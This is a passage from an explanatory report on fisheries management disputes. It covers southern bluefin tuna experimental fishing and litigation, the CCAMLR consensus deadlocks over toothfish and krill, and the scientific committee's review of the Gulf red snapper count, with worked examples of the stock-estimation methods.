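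According to Serdy, Polacheck concluded that a few boats fishing in the empty squares could not settle the dispute. Australia and Japan had given the competing catch-rate models quite similar weights, and changing the weights had little effect on the estimated chance of recovery in the 1998 assessment. Even assuming that constant squares, the most optimistic interpretation, was correct, Australia's scientists estimated a 36% chance of reaching the target, and New Zealand's estimated 40%. The main disagreement lay elsewhere, probably in assumptions about recruitment like those that had divided the scientists in 1989.

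### Japan's experimental fishing

In 1994 an outside expert suggested splitting the existing catch limit between the squares that boats were using and those they had recently left. Australia and New Zealand had accepted a similar idea in 1990, when they agreed with Japan that Japanese boats could take up to 300 tonnes for joint research, out of 1,000 tonnes that Australia had left uncaught from its quota. Japan now wanted to take the research catch on top of the limit.

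At the commission's meeting in September 1995, Japan asked for 6,000 tonnes more without mentioning research. The following month it offered the other members a choice between a commercial increase of 6,000 tonnes, an experimental quota of 6,000 tonnes a year for three years, and a mix of the two adding up to the same amount. Serdy thinks this explains why Australia and New Zealand did not at first take the experiment seriously.

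In 1996 all three governments nevertheless agreed on conditions for an experiment. They would design it together, make sure it did not endanger the stock's recovery, and agree before fishing began on how the results would enter the stock assessment and affect later decisions. Meeting the last condition meant saying in advance which results would change the decision, and the governments never did. Japan's early proposals had no rule for this. Some later ones allowed a larger catch limit after good results, but after bad results they allowed no cut beyond what would offset the experimental catch.

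Japan argued that the payback removed the risk, because Japan would catch less later if the experiment had harmed the stock. Australia and New Zealand replied that Japan had proposed no way to measure harm and was leaving them to prove any harm. Harm would take years to appear, and the extra fishing could continue until it did. If the stock collapsed before then, a smaller catch afterwards might not bring it back.

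For 1996 and 1997 Japan accepted the old limit at the last moment, because Australia would otherwise have closed its fishing zone to Japanese boats. That incentive was no longer enough for 1998, and the commission set no limit at all. The members also disagreed about what applied without an agreement. Australia and New Zealand held that everyone had to stay within the last agreed allocations. Japan claimed a right to fish on the high seas until the commission made a decision, so on its reading, blocking an agreement removed the limit.

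Japan kept its commercial catch close to the old allocation and added the experimental catch on top. Its boats fished experimentally in the southern Indian Ocean from 10 July to 31 August 1998, which took Japan 1,464 tonnes over its allocation. It caught another 2,198 tonnes in the 1999 experiment. By then a joint working group with three outside scientists had proposed allowing the 1999 season but postponing any others until the parties had agreed on rules for using the results, which Australia and New Zealand refused to accept.

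### Objections to the design

Japan wanted to replace the two bounds with a measured ratio by comparing catch rates in the empty squares with rates in the squares still being fished. Polacheck accepted that a reliable index has to account for the empty squares, but he doubted that this experiment could do it, because the ratio probably varied with place, season and the age of the fish. The 1998 results gave very different ratios depending on how the analysts defined an unfished area and which model they used.

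The boats also stayed close to familiar waters. Half of them could fish wherever they liked within the experimental area, and the other half had few restrictions. In 1998 only 3% of the fishing took place at least 120 nautical miles, about twice the length of an average longline, from the commercial grounds. For 1999 Japan assigned each zone a share of the fishing, but with wide margins, so that a zone with a target of 20% could get between 10% and 30%. When the case reached the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), Australia and New Zealand complained to the judges that the margins allowed more fishing near the usual grounds (ITLOS, *Matters for further elaboration by the Parties*, 1999).

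Serdy's sharpest criticism concerns the conclusion that Japan meant to draw. By 1998 its stated reason for the experiment had narrowed to disproving the variable squares hypothesis. Nobody had claimed that the empty squares held no fish, and one tuna caught in one of them would have been enough to disprove it. But variable squares supplied the lower bound, and dropping it would make the stock look healthier whatever the boats found. Suppose boats went into the six empty squares of the invented ocean and caught 2 fish per thousand hooks. That would disprove variable squares, and if scientists then used only constant squares, the index would be 80, a rise of 60%. The correct figure would be 4 × 8 + 6 × 2 = 44, a fall of 12%.

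An experiment that could raise the quota but not lower it was a poor way to find out how many more fish people could safely catch. Japan still had reason to object to the status quo. It had accepted the largest cut in 1989, and it argued that refusing any additional risk would waste fish that could be caught safely.

### What the courts decided

Australia and New Zealand began proceedings under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea in July 1999. A panel of five arbitrators would hear the case. The two governments asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), in Hamburg, to stop Japan's experimental fishing until the panel could meet.

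Japan told the judges that the experiment would help bring other fishing countries into the commission. Figures in the ITLOS file show that three non-members, Indonesia, Korea and Taiwan, caught about 5,000 tonnes in 1998, more than three times what Japan had taken beyond its allocation. Japan's agent argued that no country would join without a reasonable quota, that an optimistic result would allow one, and that pessimistic results would make it hard to persuade anyone. Serdy objects that Japan was assuming the experiment would support its case.

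On 27 August 1999 ITLOS ordered each country to keep its catch within the last agreed allocation. Any experimental catch had to count against that allocation unless the others agreed otherwise. The judges told the parties to act with "prudence and caution" and to resume negotiations. Japan announced that it would cut its commercial catch by 700 tonnes that season and offset the rest of the excess the following season.

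The arbitrators lifted the order on 4 August 2000 because a majority found that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. The tuna convention allows a binding settlement only if every party to a dispute consents, and the majority read this as excluding the compulsory procedure under the law of the sea. Sir Kenneth Keith of New Zealand dissented, arguing that the convention never expressly excluded it. Many lawyers have since criticised the decision.

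Neither body ruled on whether the stock was recovering, how to treat the empty squares, or whether the experiment was sound. Japan had argued that courts should not decide scientific disputes at all. The arbitrators did not need to rule on that argument, though they remarked that the dispute was not purely about scientific judgement. The interim order had, however, settled the default in favour of Australia and New Zealand for a year, and the arbitrators credited it with helping to bring the parties closer together.

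A court can examine an experiment without deciding who is right about the science. In 2014 the International Court of Justice asked whether the design of Japan's Antarctic research whaling was reasonable for achieving its stated aims, and found against Japan. Serdy argues that judges could have examined the tuna experiment in a similar way if the case had gone further, and that Australia and New Zealand might have won.

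### Handing the design to outsiders

After the award, Japan said it wanted to return to consensus and would do no more experimental fishing on its own. In November 2000 the commission asked independent scientists from outside the member governments to design a research programme. The members agreed that the scientists' recommendations would become the commission's decision unless every member agreed to change them. A single member had previously been able to block any proposal, but under this rule it could also prevent the others from changing the scientists' plan.

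The commission adopted the programme in April 2001, with better records of the actual catch, a new assessment model, tagging, and observers on fishing boats. An extra catch to test the empty squares was no longer its main element. The commission also appointed independent chairs for its scientific meetings and a panel of outside scientists to advise them.

Under its mandate, the scientific committee reports consensus, majority and minority views on the state of the stock but makes recommendations only by consensus, according to CCSBT's *31st Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee*. A scientist who disagrees can therefore hold up a recommendation without keeping the majority's findings from the commission.

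Independent advisers can assess only the work they receive. Polacheck (2012), in *Politics and independent scientific advice in RFMO processes*, describes the withdrawal of a paper from the scientific meetings of two regional fisheries organisations, largely for political reasons. He argues that nobody could discover this kind of interference from the official reports, so only those directly involved know how far it extends. Government scientists often belong to national delegations, and they still work for their governments when an outsider chairs the meeting. Polacheck saw no simple reform that would isolate the advice from politics, and he had little evidence on how common such cases were.

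The commission remained deadlocked at first, even after its scientific advice improved. In August 2001 the scientific committee agreed unanimously that the commission did not need to cut catches immediately to prevent a collapse. It added that the stock might still decline at current catches, and that how much to cut as insurance depended on how much risk the members would accept, a value judgement it left to the governments. Japan then asked for 500 tonnes more to share among the members, the others refused, and the commission again set no limit.

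The members considered a provisional limit based on current catches, but they could not agree on how much Indonesia was catching. Better monitoring at Indonesian docks resolved most of that uncertainty by April 2003. In October the commission adopted a limit of 14,030 tonnes, which included shares for Korea and Taiwan and left the three founders with their 1989 allocations. By then Japan had accepted that the stock could not reach the 1980 level by 2020. But Serdy attributes Japan's change of position mainly to a glut of tuna on the Japanese market, which had lowered prices and made the extra fish Japan had been demanding less valuable.

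### Catches missing from the record

In 2006 an independent panel reviewed Japanese market statistics, and the commission concluded from its findings that longliners had taken very large unreported catches of southern bluefin since at least the early 1990s (Polacheck 2012, *Assessment of IUU fishing for Southern Bluefin Tuna*). Nobody could say for certain which fleets were responsible, but the scientific committee assumed that Japanese boats had taken a significant part. There were also questions about Australia's figures, including how it counted the fish in its cages.

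Polacheck thought it plausible that crews had logged southern bluefin as other tuna species or had misreported where they fished. If a crew catches 10 southern bluefin and logs 3 as another species, the recorded catch rate is 30% too low. If the share mislabeled changes from year to year, the recorded catch rate can rise or fall while the stock stays the same. False positions assign catches to the wrong squares, so the map of fished and empty squares that the two sides had argued over for a decade may have been wrong.

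The total catch matters as well, because a model given only the reported catch attributes too little of a decline to fishing. It may compensate by estimating that the stock breeds more slowly than it does, or that it was smaller to begin with. The false records therefore left scientists unsure how productive the stock was, rather than simply making the assessments too optimistic, and more analysis of the same logbooks could not resolve this uncertainty. Polacheck called for minimum standards for checking catch, effort and landing figures before scientists use them in an assessment.

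The commission adopted its first management strategy in 2005 but could not put it into effect. The strategy was a formula for setting the quota from catch data, which would have been hard to trust when nobody knew how much tuna had been caught.

### The 2011 procedure

The commission failed to agree on a new procedure in 2010. *Make or break time for southern bluefin tuna* (Barlow, 2011) reports that the breeding stock was at about 5% of its original size when members met in Sydney in August 2011. Australia's delegation said the stock would not reach the interim target of 20% by 2020 even with no fishing.

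The proposed Bali procedure came with more hopeful projections. It would use two indicators, an aerial survey of young tuna in the Great Australian Bight and the catch rates of Japanese longliners. The survey gave scientists a measure that did not depend on fishing logbooks. But young fish take years to reach breeding age, so conservation groups warned that a good survey did not mean the stock had recovered, and Humane Society International asked for a catch limit of zero. Australia's tuna industry wanted an immediate increase of 25%.

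The main sceptic was Japan, which had the largest quota and bought about 80% of the world's catch. Its chief delegate, Kenji Kagawa, said his delegation felt uneasy about the scientific committee's optimistic outcome, which Barlow describes as a complete turnaround from the two previous years. Kagawa suspected a serious problem in the projection model, the assessment methods, or the procedure itself, which relied on the same model. In the 1990s Japan had defended the optimistic projections and Australia had doubted them. Japan's reversal makes it harder to dismiss its earlier position as just an excuse for a larger quota, although Barlow's report does not show what Japan stood to gain from caution in 2011. Kagawa's concern was also technically fair, because a procedure that performs well on simulated fish may fail if the simulations share its mistakes.

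By then, continued deadlock would have hurt every member that fished. Barlow reports that governments might have used CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, to ban international trade in the tuna, which would have cut off supplies to Japan. Australia told the meeting to expect a concerted effort to take the decisions away from the commission if members failed to agree. The members adopted the procedure in Bali in October 2011.

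### The Cape Town Procedure

In 2019 the commission replaced it with the Cape Town Procedure, which CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) describes. The target is an even chance that by 2035 the stock will exceed 30% of its original *total reproductive output*, an estimate of how much the whole population can reproduce that gives older fish more weight than young adults. The stock reached its lowest point in 2009, at about 10% of the original level. The procedure calculates a catch limit for three years at a time and can raise it by no more than 3,000 tonnes, so one promising set of figures cannot cause a sudden jump in fishing.

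It still uses Japanese longline catch rates, but its other two inputs come from genetics. In *gene-tagging*, scientists take tissue from two-year-old tuna, release the fish, and look for the same DNA in a later catch. Suppose they release 5,000 and find 25 of them among 10,000 fish caught the next year. One fish in 400 in that catch was tagged, so the age group numbered about 400 × 5,000, or 2 million.

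*Close-kin mark-recapture* estimates the number of adults by finding parents and their offspring. Every juvenile has two parents, so if there are *N* adults, the chance that a randomly chosen adult is a parent of a particular juvenile is 2/*N*. If scientists compare 5,000 juveniles with 5,000 adults, they make 25 million comparisons. Finding 50 matches would imply

*N* = 2 × 25,000,000 / 50 = 1,000,000 adults.

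The real calculations also allow for age, deaths and the greater fertility of larger fish. Neither method depends on captains' reports of how many hooks they set or where they set them. Reliance on those reports had undermined the earlier assessments.

The empty squares remained a problem for the third input. In 2020 the scientists found that one unusually high catch-rate value came from how their statistical models filled in missing squares. The Japanese fleet had kept shrinking, so the models were filling ever larger gaps from fewer observations. The scientists have been developing better methods since 2021. Data from other countries' fleets might help, but some members have difficulty sharing it in enough detail. The members argued over the empty squares in the 1990s, but now they can keep setting quotas while the scientists work on the problem.

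### When the formula no longer fits the facts

Like the whaling formula, the tuna procedure is only as reliable as its simulation trials, so the members agreed on a process for *exceptional circumstances*. Each year the scientific committee checks the latest indicators and data against the procedure's assumptions, and every three years it can also use a full stock assessment. If something falls outside the range tested in the simulations, the committee judges how serious it is and advises whether to change the catch limit. Otherwise it recommends the limit the formula produced. The governments keep their vetoes, but a member who objects to the limit has to argue that something specific has gone wrong.

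The committee found exceptional circumstances in 2025 because the commission's financial constraints had led to changes in the gene-tagging programme for 2025 and 2026. Those changes put one of the three inputs in doubt. The committee urged the members to restore the programme and find long-term funding for it, and warned that they would otherwise be operating outside the procedure they had adopted. The scientists would then have to test whether the procedure was still safe with the altered data.

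Despite these concerns, the committee recommended raising the limit from 20,647 to 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029, the largest increase the procedure allows. It had some grounds for confidence because the most recent assessment, from 2023, estimated that the stock was at 23% of its original reproductive output and rising. Members also accept an increase more easily than a cut, since a government has little reason to question missing data when the formula would give its fleet more fish. The 2025 decision is therefore weak evidence of whether members would accept a reduction of 3,000 tonnes based on equally incomplete data.

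The 2026 assessment put the stock at 28% of its original reproductive output, with an interval of 21% to 37%. CCSBT calls this a 95% interval in its text but labels it the 10th to 90th percentiles in its table, which would be an 80% interval. Fishing pressure was about 55% of the level that would produce the maximum sustainable yield. Projections summarised by CCSBT after its 2026 meeting show the stock meeting the 2035 target by 2028.

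The same year brought a second case of exceptional circumstances, because the Japanese catch rate for 2025 was unusually high. Thirty years earlier, such a figure might have started another argument about whether fish were becoming more plentiful or boats were concentrating in the best squares. The scientific committee agreed that the value was exceptional but judged the risk to the stock low, because the longer trend in catch rates was also positive. It left its advice unchanged, and the members adopted the limit of 23,647 tonnes and agreed on how to share it. The high catch rate could not have raised that limit, because the committee had calculated it in August 2025, before the full year's rate was available, and the increase was already at its maximum.

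## Antarctic toothfish and krill: one member's objection under a consensus rule

Antarctic fisheries scientists also use a rule agreed in advance to turn a stock assessment into a catch limit. In 2021 they agreed that they had applied the rule correctly to the toothfish around South Georgia. Russia rejected the result anyway, and the fishery has had no international limit since.

The Antarctic commission, CCAMLR, has 27 members, made up of 26 countries and the European Union. Its convention, signed in 1980, requires them to keep fished populations large enough to reproduce reliably and to avoid ecological changes that could not be reversed within two or three decades. Working groups of scientists review surveys and stock assessments and report to a Scientific Committee. The committee advises the commission, which must use the best scientific evidence available but can act only by consensus.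 The committee also tries to agree on its advice, so a government can object twice, first by dissenting in the committee's report and then by vetoing the decision in the commission.

### The stock assessment and Russia's objection

Goodman reports in *Fishing feud at end of the world split US and UK* that Patagonian toothfish live for up to 50 years and sell as Chilean sea bass, at $32 a pound in one American supermarket chain. One of the main fisheries is around South Georgia, an island that Britain controls and Argentina claims, in waters that CCAMLR calls Subarea 48.3. The catch there peaked at 7,491 tonnes in 2003 and was 1,813 tonnes in 2021 (CCAMLR, 2021).

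Two British government scientists, Earl and Readdy (2021), produced the disputed assessment, *Assessment of Patagonian Toothfish (Dissostichus eleginoides) in Subarea 48.3*. They estimated the spawning stock at 47% of its unfished size (95% interval 43% to 53%). CCAMLR's decision rule allowed 2,153 tonnes of removals a year. After accounting for the fish that marine mammals take off the lines, they calculated a catch limit of 2,072 tonnes, 11% below the previous season's limit.

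Russia submitted a paper to CCAMLR's Scientific Committee calling for the fishery to close. Russia argued that since the 2008/09 season the boats had depended on fish less than a metre long, many of them immature or about to breed for the first time. It said the catch of such a long-lived species should contain many sizes and ages, as it does for the related Antarctic toothfish in the Ross Sea. It took the shortage of large fish as a sign that the stock was shrinking.

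Britain answered by summarising how the committee and its working groups had reviewed earlier versions of the paper since 2018. The reviewers had found that Russia combined data from different sources without standardising them. They found no systematic fall in the size at which the fish mature, and the share of immature fish in the catch was similar to that in CCAMLR's other toothfish fisheries. The committee also rejected the comparison with the Ross Sea because Antarctic toothfish grow differently and reach much larger sizes.

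The reviewers added that any fished stock has fewer large fish. Suppose 1,000 young fish join a stock each year and 10% of all the fish die naturally. In the long run the stock numbers 10,000, and about 12% of the fish have been in it for at least 20 years. If fishing raises the yearly death rate to 15%, the stock falls to about 6,700 and stabilizes there, with the share of these older fish down to about 4%. An overfished stock would lose its old fish too, so scientists cannot tell from the sizes in the catch alone whether a limit is safe. They also need an estimate of how many fish there are, which is one reason they tag toothfish.

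Russia questioned whether the catch limit was cautious enough, though it did not dispute that the scientists had followed the agreed procedure. Every other member thought the limit was sufficiently cautious. A Russian scientist, Svetlana Kasatkina, said the same procedure and decision rules gave acceptable results for the other toothfish stocks. Other members replied that if the rules were wrong for South Georgia, they were wrong everywhere. Because members could not agree on this, the committee gave no consensus advice on any of the toothfish stocks it had assessed, including an Australian one whose assessment nobody had challenged. Australia's representative complained that there was no scientific reason for withholding the advice.

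### Was the science a pretext?

Kasatkina's exception for the other stocks is a problem for Russia's argument, because a high share of young fish could justify closing South Georgia alone only if that fishery differed from the rest, and the comparison of catches had shown that it didn't. Many members also complained that Russia had repeated the same argument for three years without taking account of the reviews.

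Russia asks for a different standard of evidence for krill than for toothfish. According to CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025), Russia argued that members needed scientific criteria for measuring the krill fishery's effect on the ecosystem before they could decide how to spread the catch. For toothfish, it wanted to close a fishery that every other member's scientists considered safe. Russia has also blocked a toothfish research programme that several countries want to run off East Antarctica, because their boats would use different types of longline. The others propose to measure the differences and correct for them. The relevant rule's wording is "calibration/standardisation" of the gear, and CCAMLR's secretariat confirmed that either is enough, but Russia still insists on standard gear.

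Relations were already poor. In an earlier dispute over a Russian vessel, the *Palmer*, Russia accused New Zealand of forging evidence and refused to provide the vessel's tracking data, according to Dialogue Earth's *Controversy over Russian vessel in Antarctica reveals CCAMLR shortcomings*. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, a group of conservation organisations that observes the meetings, records that in 2021 members could not agree even on minor matters (ASOC, 2022). These disputes make it more plausible that the toothfish veto was part of a wider political fight, but they provide little evidence about the fish.

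Some evidence suggests that Russia was not simply trying to obstruct Britain. It had been making the scientific argument since 2018, although it blocked the limit shortly before it invaded Ukraine, and the two might be connected. Russia has also accepted limits that it could have blocked for icefish around South Georgia and for toothfish around the South Sandwich Islands, which Britain also controls, though the latest limit there for Patagonian toothfish was only 33 tonnes.

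Russia answered in 2021 that the British paper contained no data on overuse of the stock. The Russian scientist A. Petrov said CCAMLR had solved a similar problem with immature toothfish in the Ross Sea by closing areas and including them in a marine reserve. George Watters of the United States replied that his country and New Zealand had not proposed the reserve for that reason.

Russia's scientific case looks weak, but governments can sincerely believe weak arguments. A government that honestly doubted the science and one that wanted leverage over Britain would both submit a paper, dissent in the committee and veto the limit, so outsiders can infer almost nothing about the motive from the veto. The consensus rule does not require an objector to say in advance what evidence would change its mind, or to give up the veto if that evidence appears.

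Members looked for ways to test the objection. Some proposed an independent peer review of Russia's paper, and the committee recommended a workshop on whether the decision rules were cautious enough, provided that Russia's scientists supplied the information requested in earlier reviews. In 2025 New Zealand recalled that in its 2024 report the committee had found no scientific justification for blocking a limit. The commission has since backed further work to test toothfish catch rules in simulations, much as scientists did for whales. The results might address Russia's stated concern, but Russia could still block a limit.

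### Fishing without an agreed limit

Britain licensed four British-flagged vessels to fish around South Georgia without the commission's agreement, according to MercoPress (2022). The island's government set its own catch limit of 1,670 tonnes, about a fifth less than the limit Russia had vetoed. By 2025, according to Argentina, the other countries that had fished there had stopped.

Whether the British boats are fishing legally depends largely on a measure that CCAMLR adopted in 1986. Under it, the commission "shall establish such limitations or other measures, as necessary" around South Georgia for each season. Britain argues that this tells the commission to act but does not ban fishing if the commission fails to do so. Norway agreed in 2025, saying that a prohibition must be explicit. Argentina replied that members had adopted the measure to prevent fishing without a limit, and warned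 that on the British reading, any country could do as it liked wherever members failed to agree. China and Russia also consider the fishing illegal.

The dispute reached an American court because the United States bans imports of seafood caught in violation of CCAMLR's measures. In September 2022 American officials refused to let Southern Cross Seafoods, a small Texas importer, bring in toothfish from the British-licensed fishery. The company sued the following month, calling the refusal arbitrary and illegal, according to Goodman (2022).

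The ruling in *Southern Cross Seafoods, LLC v. United States*, by the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, gives evidence for and against the view that boats may legally fish without a catch limit. Before 1986, boats regularly caught toothfish around South Georgia without any limit, which suggests that they did not need one. But when Russia blocked the limit in 2021, Britain said that an established fishery had been "completely blocked" for the first time in CCAMLR's history. The court took this as a sign that Britain then believed no fishing was allowed without a limit. American officials argued in their refusal letter that if boats could fish without a limit, any country that wanted to fish without restriction could do so by blocking consensus.

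Judge David Leibowitz ruled for the government on 31 March 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Judge blocks imports of some Chilean sea bass from Antarctica* (2025). The decision settled what the importer could bring into the United States but did not settle whether Britain could license boats. It also left the United States enforcing a closure that its delegation had called scientifically unjustified in 2021.

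The American argument also applies in the opposite direction, because if a missing limit bans fishing, a country that wants a fishery closed can close it by blocking consensus. Keeping the last agreed limit in force, as Australia and New Zealand wanted for southern bluefin tuna, would remove much of the incentive to block consensus, although an old limit could then stay in place after the stock had declined.

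The veto protects Britain as well. Russia wanted CCAMLR to add two British-flagged vessels, the *Argos Helena* and the *Nordic Prince*, to its list of illegal fishing vessels. Argentina agreed, but Britain rejected the charge and the members did not reach consensus to list them.

### How the krill measure lapsed

For krill, CCAMLR has a limit that stays in force when members disagree. It allows a catch of 620,000 tonnes a year across four neighbouring areas in the Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean. Members set it by adding up the highest catches that boats had reported in each area, rather than by estimating how much krill there was. It is meant to hold until they agree how to divide a limit of 5.61 million tonnes among smaller areas. According to The Fish Site, the current limit is less than 1% of the roughly 63 million tonnes of krill that scientists estimated from a 2019 survey.

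A catch that small could still harm penguins, seals and whales if all the boats fished where the animals feed. In 2009 CCAMLR therefore added a second measure that divided the catch among the four areas and allowed no more than 155,000 tonnes near the Antarctic Peninsula. Unlike the overall limit, it would expire unless members renewed it.

In July 2024 members met in Incheon, South Korea, to combine new krill rules with a protected area near the Antarctic Peninsula, according to CCAMLR's *Summary of Outcomes* (2025). Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy (2024) write in *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* that many left believing the main countries had reached an understanding. But that October members failed to agree on the package, and China and Russia then blocked renewal of the measure that spread the catch across different areas. The overall limit remained,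 but boats could now take all of it in one place.

The krill fleet caught 624,917 tonnes during the 2024/25 season, 4,917 more than the limit. About 58% of the catch, roughly 362,000 tonnes, came from near the Peninsula. That was more than twice the previous season's catch there and 2.3 times the old cap for that area. In July 2025 the fleet reached the overall limit for the first time, according to Fish Focus' *CCAMLR 44th Annual Session* (2025). UA.News dates the early end of the season to August.

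Voluntary restraint did not replace the lapsed measure. Some members recalled that the Association of Responsible Krill harvesting companies (ARK), an industry group, had promised to keep to the old division of the catch, but said this had not happened. Chile said its fleet had left the waters near the Peninsula once the total catch there reached 155,000 tonnes. ARK's members still avoid voluntary zones covering 74,000 square kilometres of penguin feeding grounds, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025).

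In 2025 CCAMLR's scientists advised that the 620,000-tonne krill limit was not precautionary on its own and that members urgently needed to spread out the catch. China answered that boats naturally gather where the fishing is good and that this had caused no ecological harm near the Antarctic Peninsula that year. Some members wanted a definition of "concentration" and a measurement of its effects before accepting the advice. Boats could keep concentrating while members waited for both. In the toothfish case, by contrast, most governments treat the lack of a measurement as grounds for a ban.

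Members other than China and Russia also held out for conditions. The countries negotiating an interim deal agreed on some points, including a higher cap near the Peninsula, but differed over raising the overall limit and closing some areas to fishing. Many members thought the best available science supported a limit of 668,101 tonnes for the Peninsula area, more than four times the old cap, but the limit had not been adopted because members disagreed over how to apply it. Chile said it would accept no increase beyond 620,000 tonnes for the whole region without the protected area it had proposed with Argentina. Some members wanted to restore the old measure for a year, but that failed too, as did later proposals from Norway and the United States.

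### The 2026 meeting

In October 2026, after the krill fishery's second early closure, members still could not agree on how to spread the catch, according to Fishnews' *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ*, an account from Russia's fisheries research institute. They also failed to agree on Britain's proposed toothfish limit for 2026/27. The institute says the South Georgia fishery is still closed and attributes the lack of consensus to Russia's position.

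The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas* reports that many members agreed to keep negotiating over the protected area between meetings. Meanwhile, krill boats can take the whole 620,000 tonnes from any of the four areas in the 2026/27 season. There are no national shares, so each fleet has a reason to catch as much as it can before the others reach the limit.

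## Gulf red snapper: an advisory committee that votes and a law that demands a number

A regional fishery council in the United States must set a catch limit even for a disputed stock, whereas CCAMLR has left one at South Georgia without a limit. In 2006 Congress amended the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main federal fisheries law, to require annual catch limits for nearly all the stocks that the eight councils manage. Each council appoints a scientific and statistical committee and may not set a catch limit higher than the committee recommends. The committee can decide by majority vote, so one dissenting scientist cannot hold up its advice.

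The Gulf Council manages red snapper in the federal waters of the Gulf of Mexico. Its 17 voting members include state officials, commercial and recreational fishermen, and a federal official. In 2021, after a new study found nearly three times as many snapper as the official stock assessment had, the council's scientific committee had to decide whether people could catch more.

### How uncertainty lowers the limit

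The committee recommends two figures. The *overfishing limit* is its estimate of the most that people can catch in a year without overfishing the stock. The *acceptable biological catch* is normally lower, to allow for error in that estimate, and the council cannot set a catch limit above it.

Federal guidelines allow at most a 50% chance of overfishing, and a council can choose a lower risk. In one common method, scientists describe their uncertainty with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and calculate

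acceptable catch = overfishing limit × e^(*zs*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the curve, and *z* depends on the chosen risk: 0 for a 50% chance of overfishing, −0.25 for 40% and −0.52 for 30%. With an overfishing limit of 20 million pounds, the formula gives these acceptable catches:

| Standard deviation | At 40% risk (million pounds) | At 30% risk (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.5 | 19.0 |
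| 0.3 | 18.5 | 17.1 |
| 0.6 | 17.2 | 14.6 |

As with the whaling formula, better data allow a larger catch from the same central estimate.

### The Great Red Snapper Count

Recreational anglers and federal regulators had fought over red snapper for years, according to the Associated Press' *New Study Triples Estimate Of Red Snapper In Gulf Of Mexico*. Congress paid for a count independent of the federal assessment. *Estimating the Absolute Abundance of Age-2+ Red Snapper* (Stunz, Patterson and colleagues, 2021) estimates how many red snapper aged two or older live in US Gulf waters.

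The researchers divided the sea floor by region, depth and habitat, measured the density of fish at sample sites, and scaled up to the whole area or the total number of reefs. On reefs they used cameras on remotely operated vehicles, and sonar where the water was murky. Sonar detects fish without identifying the species, so they multiplied its counts by the proportion of fish in nearby video that were red snapper. Over pipelines and open bottom they towed camera sleds.

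They also fished the same artificial reefs off Alabama and Mississippi more than once and measured how far the catch fell. If one set of lines catches 30 fish and an identical second set catches 20, removing 30 fish has cut the catch by a third, so the reef originally held about 90. They also tagged fish, mostly on reefs, and paid anglers $250 for each one reported. Anglers reported about 30% of the tagged fish, which suggested heavier fishing than the official assessment had estimated.

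The draft report estimated the population at 110 million, with a standard error of 11%. News reports compared this with an official figure of 36 million, which would make the count three times the official number. The Gulf Council's *Review of The Great Red Snapper Count* (2021) gives the assessment's projection for 2017 as about 41 million, which makes it about 2.7 times.

Most of the extra fish were on what the team called uncharacterised bottom, the sand, mud and scattered relief that nobody had mapped in detail. It held about 68 million fish, or 62% of the total. The other 42 million were on known reefs and structures. That was almost exactly the number in the official assessment, which relied mainly on data from current fishing grounds. The match seemed to suggest that the assessment had counted the reef fish correctly and missed the rest, which the Harte Research Institute's *The Great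 Red Snapper Count* calls a "cryptic biomass".

Kai Lorenzen, the committee's vice chair, warned that the match might be a coincidence. The assessment might instead have assumed too few natural deaths, which would make the whole stock look smaller. He added that a federal longline survey thought to track the open-bottom fish showed the same history of depletion and recovery as other surveys, so fishing had probably affected those fish too.

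### Objections to the sampling

The committee and three outside consultants reviewed the draft over three days in the spring of 2021. Their main concern was the estimate for the open bottom. One towed camera system had recorded 10,099 red snapper over pipelines but only 255 over open bottom, and the team had combined those 255 with data from other equipment to estimate that tens of millions lived there. About 88% of the observations in the main analysis contained no red snapper.

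The Louisiana estimate came largely from Texas data. Benny Gallaway, a committee member, thought Louisiana might have only a quarter as many large working reefs as the team had assumed, because companies keep removing old oil platforms. In Florida, sonar and video initially gave densities that differed ninefold. Lorenzen asked whether the team had planned to calibrate its methods against one another. Robert Ahrens, who ran the main analysis, said it had not, because the investigators were optimistic that the results would be comparable.

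Reviewers also thought the 11% error was far too small. The team had cut its pipeline video into 15-second clips and treated the sampled clips as independent, although neighbouring clips show nearly the same water. If 100 clips from four tows contain only as much information as four independent observations, the true standard error is five times the calculated one. Lynne Stokes, the statistician who checked the variance, replied that using totals for whole tows avoids this problem. Steve Cadrin, one of the consultants, still found 11% unrealistic for such a large and varied region.

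Greg Stunz, who led the study, thought 110 million was probably too low, because cameras miss fish in murky water and sonar misses fish close to the bottom. Another consultant, David Eggleston, agreed, but some reviewers suspected that the open-bottom figure was too high. Clay Porch, who directs the federal laboratory responsible for the official assessment, told the reviewers not to set too high a standard, since no study is perfect. By then they were arguing more about how much evidence was enough than about the data.

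The advisory committee voted 21 to 1, with five abstentions, that the count was representative for the eastern Gulf but highly uncertain for the western Gulf, and that the true error was substantially larger than 11%. The team later revised its estimates, and Mississippi-Alabama Sea Grant gives the new figures.

| Region | Draft, March 2021 (millions) | Revised (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 23 | 22 |
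| Louisiana | 29 | 17.4 |
| Mississippi and Alabama | 10 | 8.5 |
| Florida | 48 | 70 |
| Pipelines | not listed separately | 0.5 |
| Total | 110 | 118.5 |

The total rose by only 8%, but Louisiana's figure fell by 40% and Florida's rose by 46%. Changes that large support the reviewers' view of the error. They also make it harder to accept that the eastern estimate was the reliable one, because Florida is in the east.

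### Two votes on the catch

A full stock assessment using the new count would not produce usable advice until at least 2024, so the committee worked from a quick interim analysis. Matt Smith, a federal scientist, projected catches from the snapper on reefs alone, from those plus 15% of the snapper on open bottom, and from the whole population. All three projections gave higher limits than the existing ones. He warned that a limit based on fish the boats do not reach would probably deplete the areas the boats do reach.

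Members asked him to repeat the calculation with 85 million fish, two standard errors below the draft estimate. They then chose an overfishing limit that included 13% of the fish on open bottom, but they based the acceptable catch on the federal longline survey, whose results had peaked in 2016 and declined since.

| | Before (million pounds) | April 2021 (million pounds) | Change | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
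| Overfishing limit | 15.5 | 25.6 | +65% | 13 to 8 |
| Acceptable catch | 15.1 | 15.4 | +2% | 11 to 10 |

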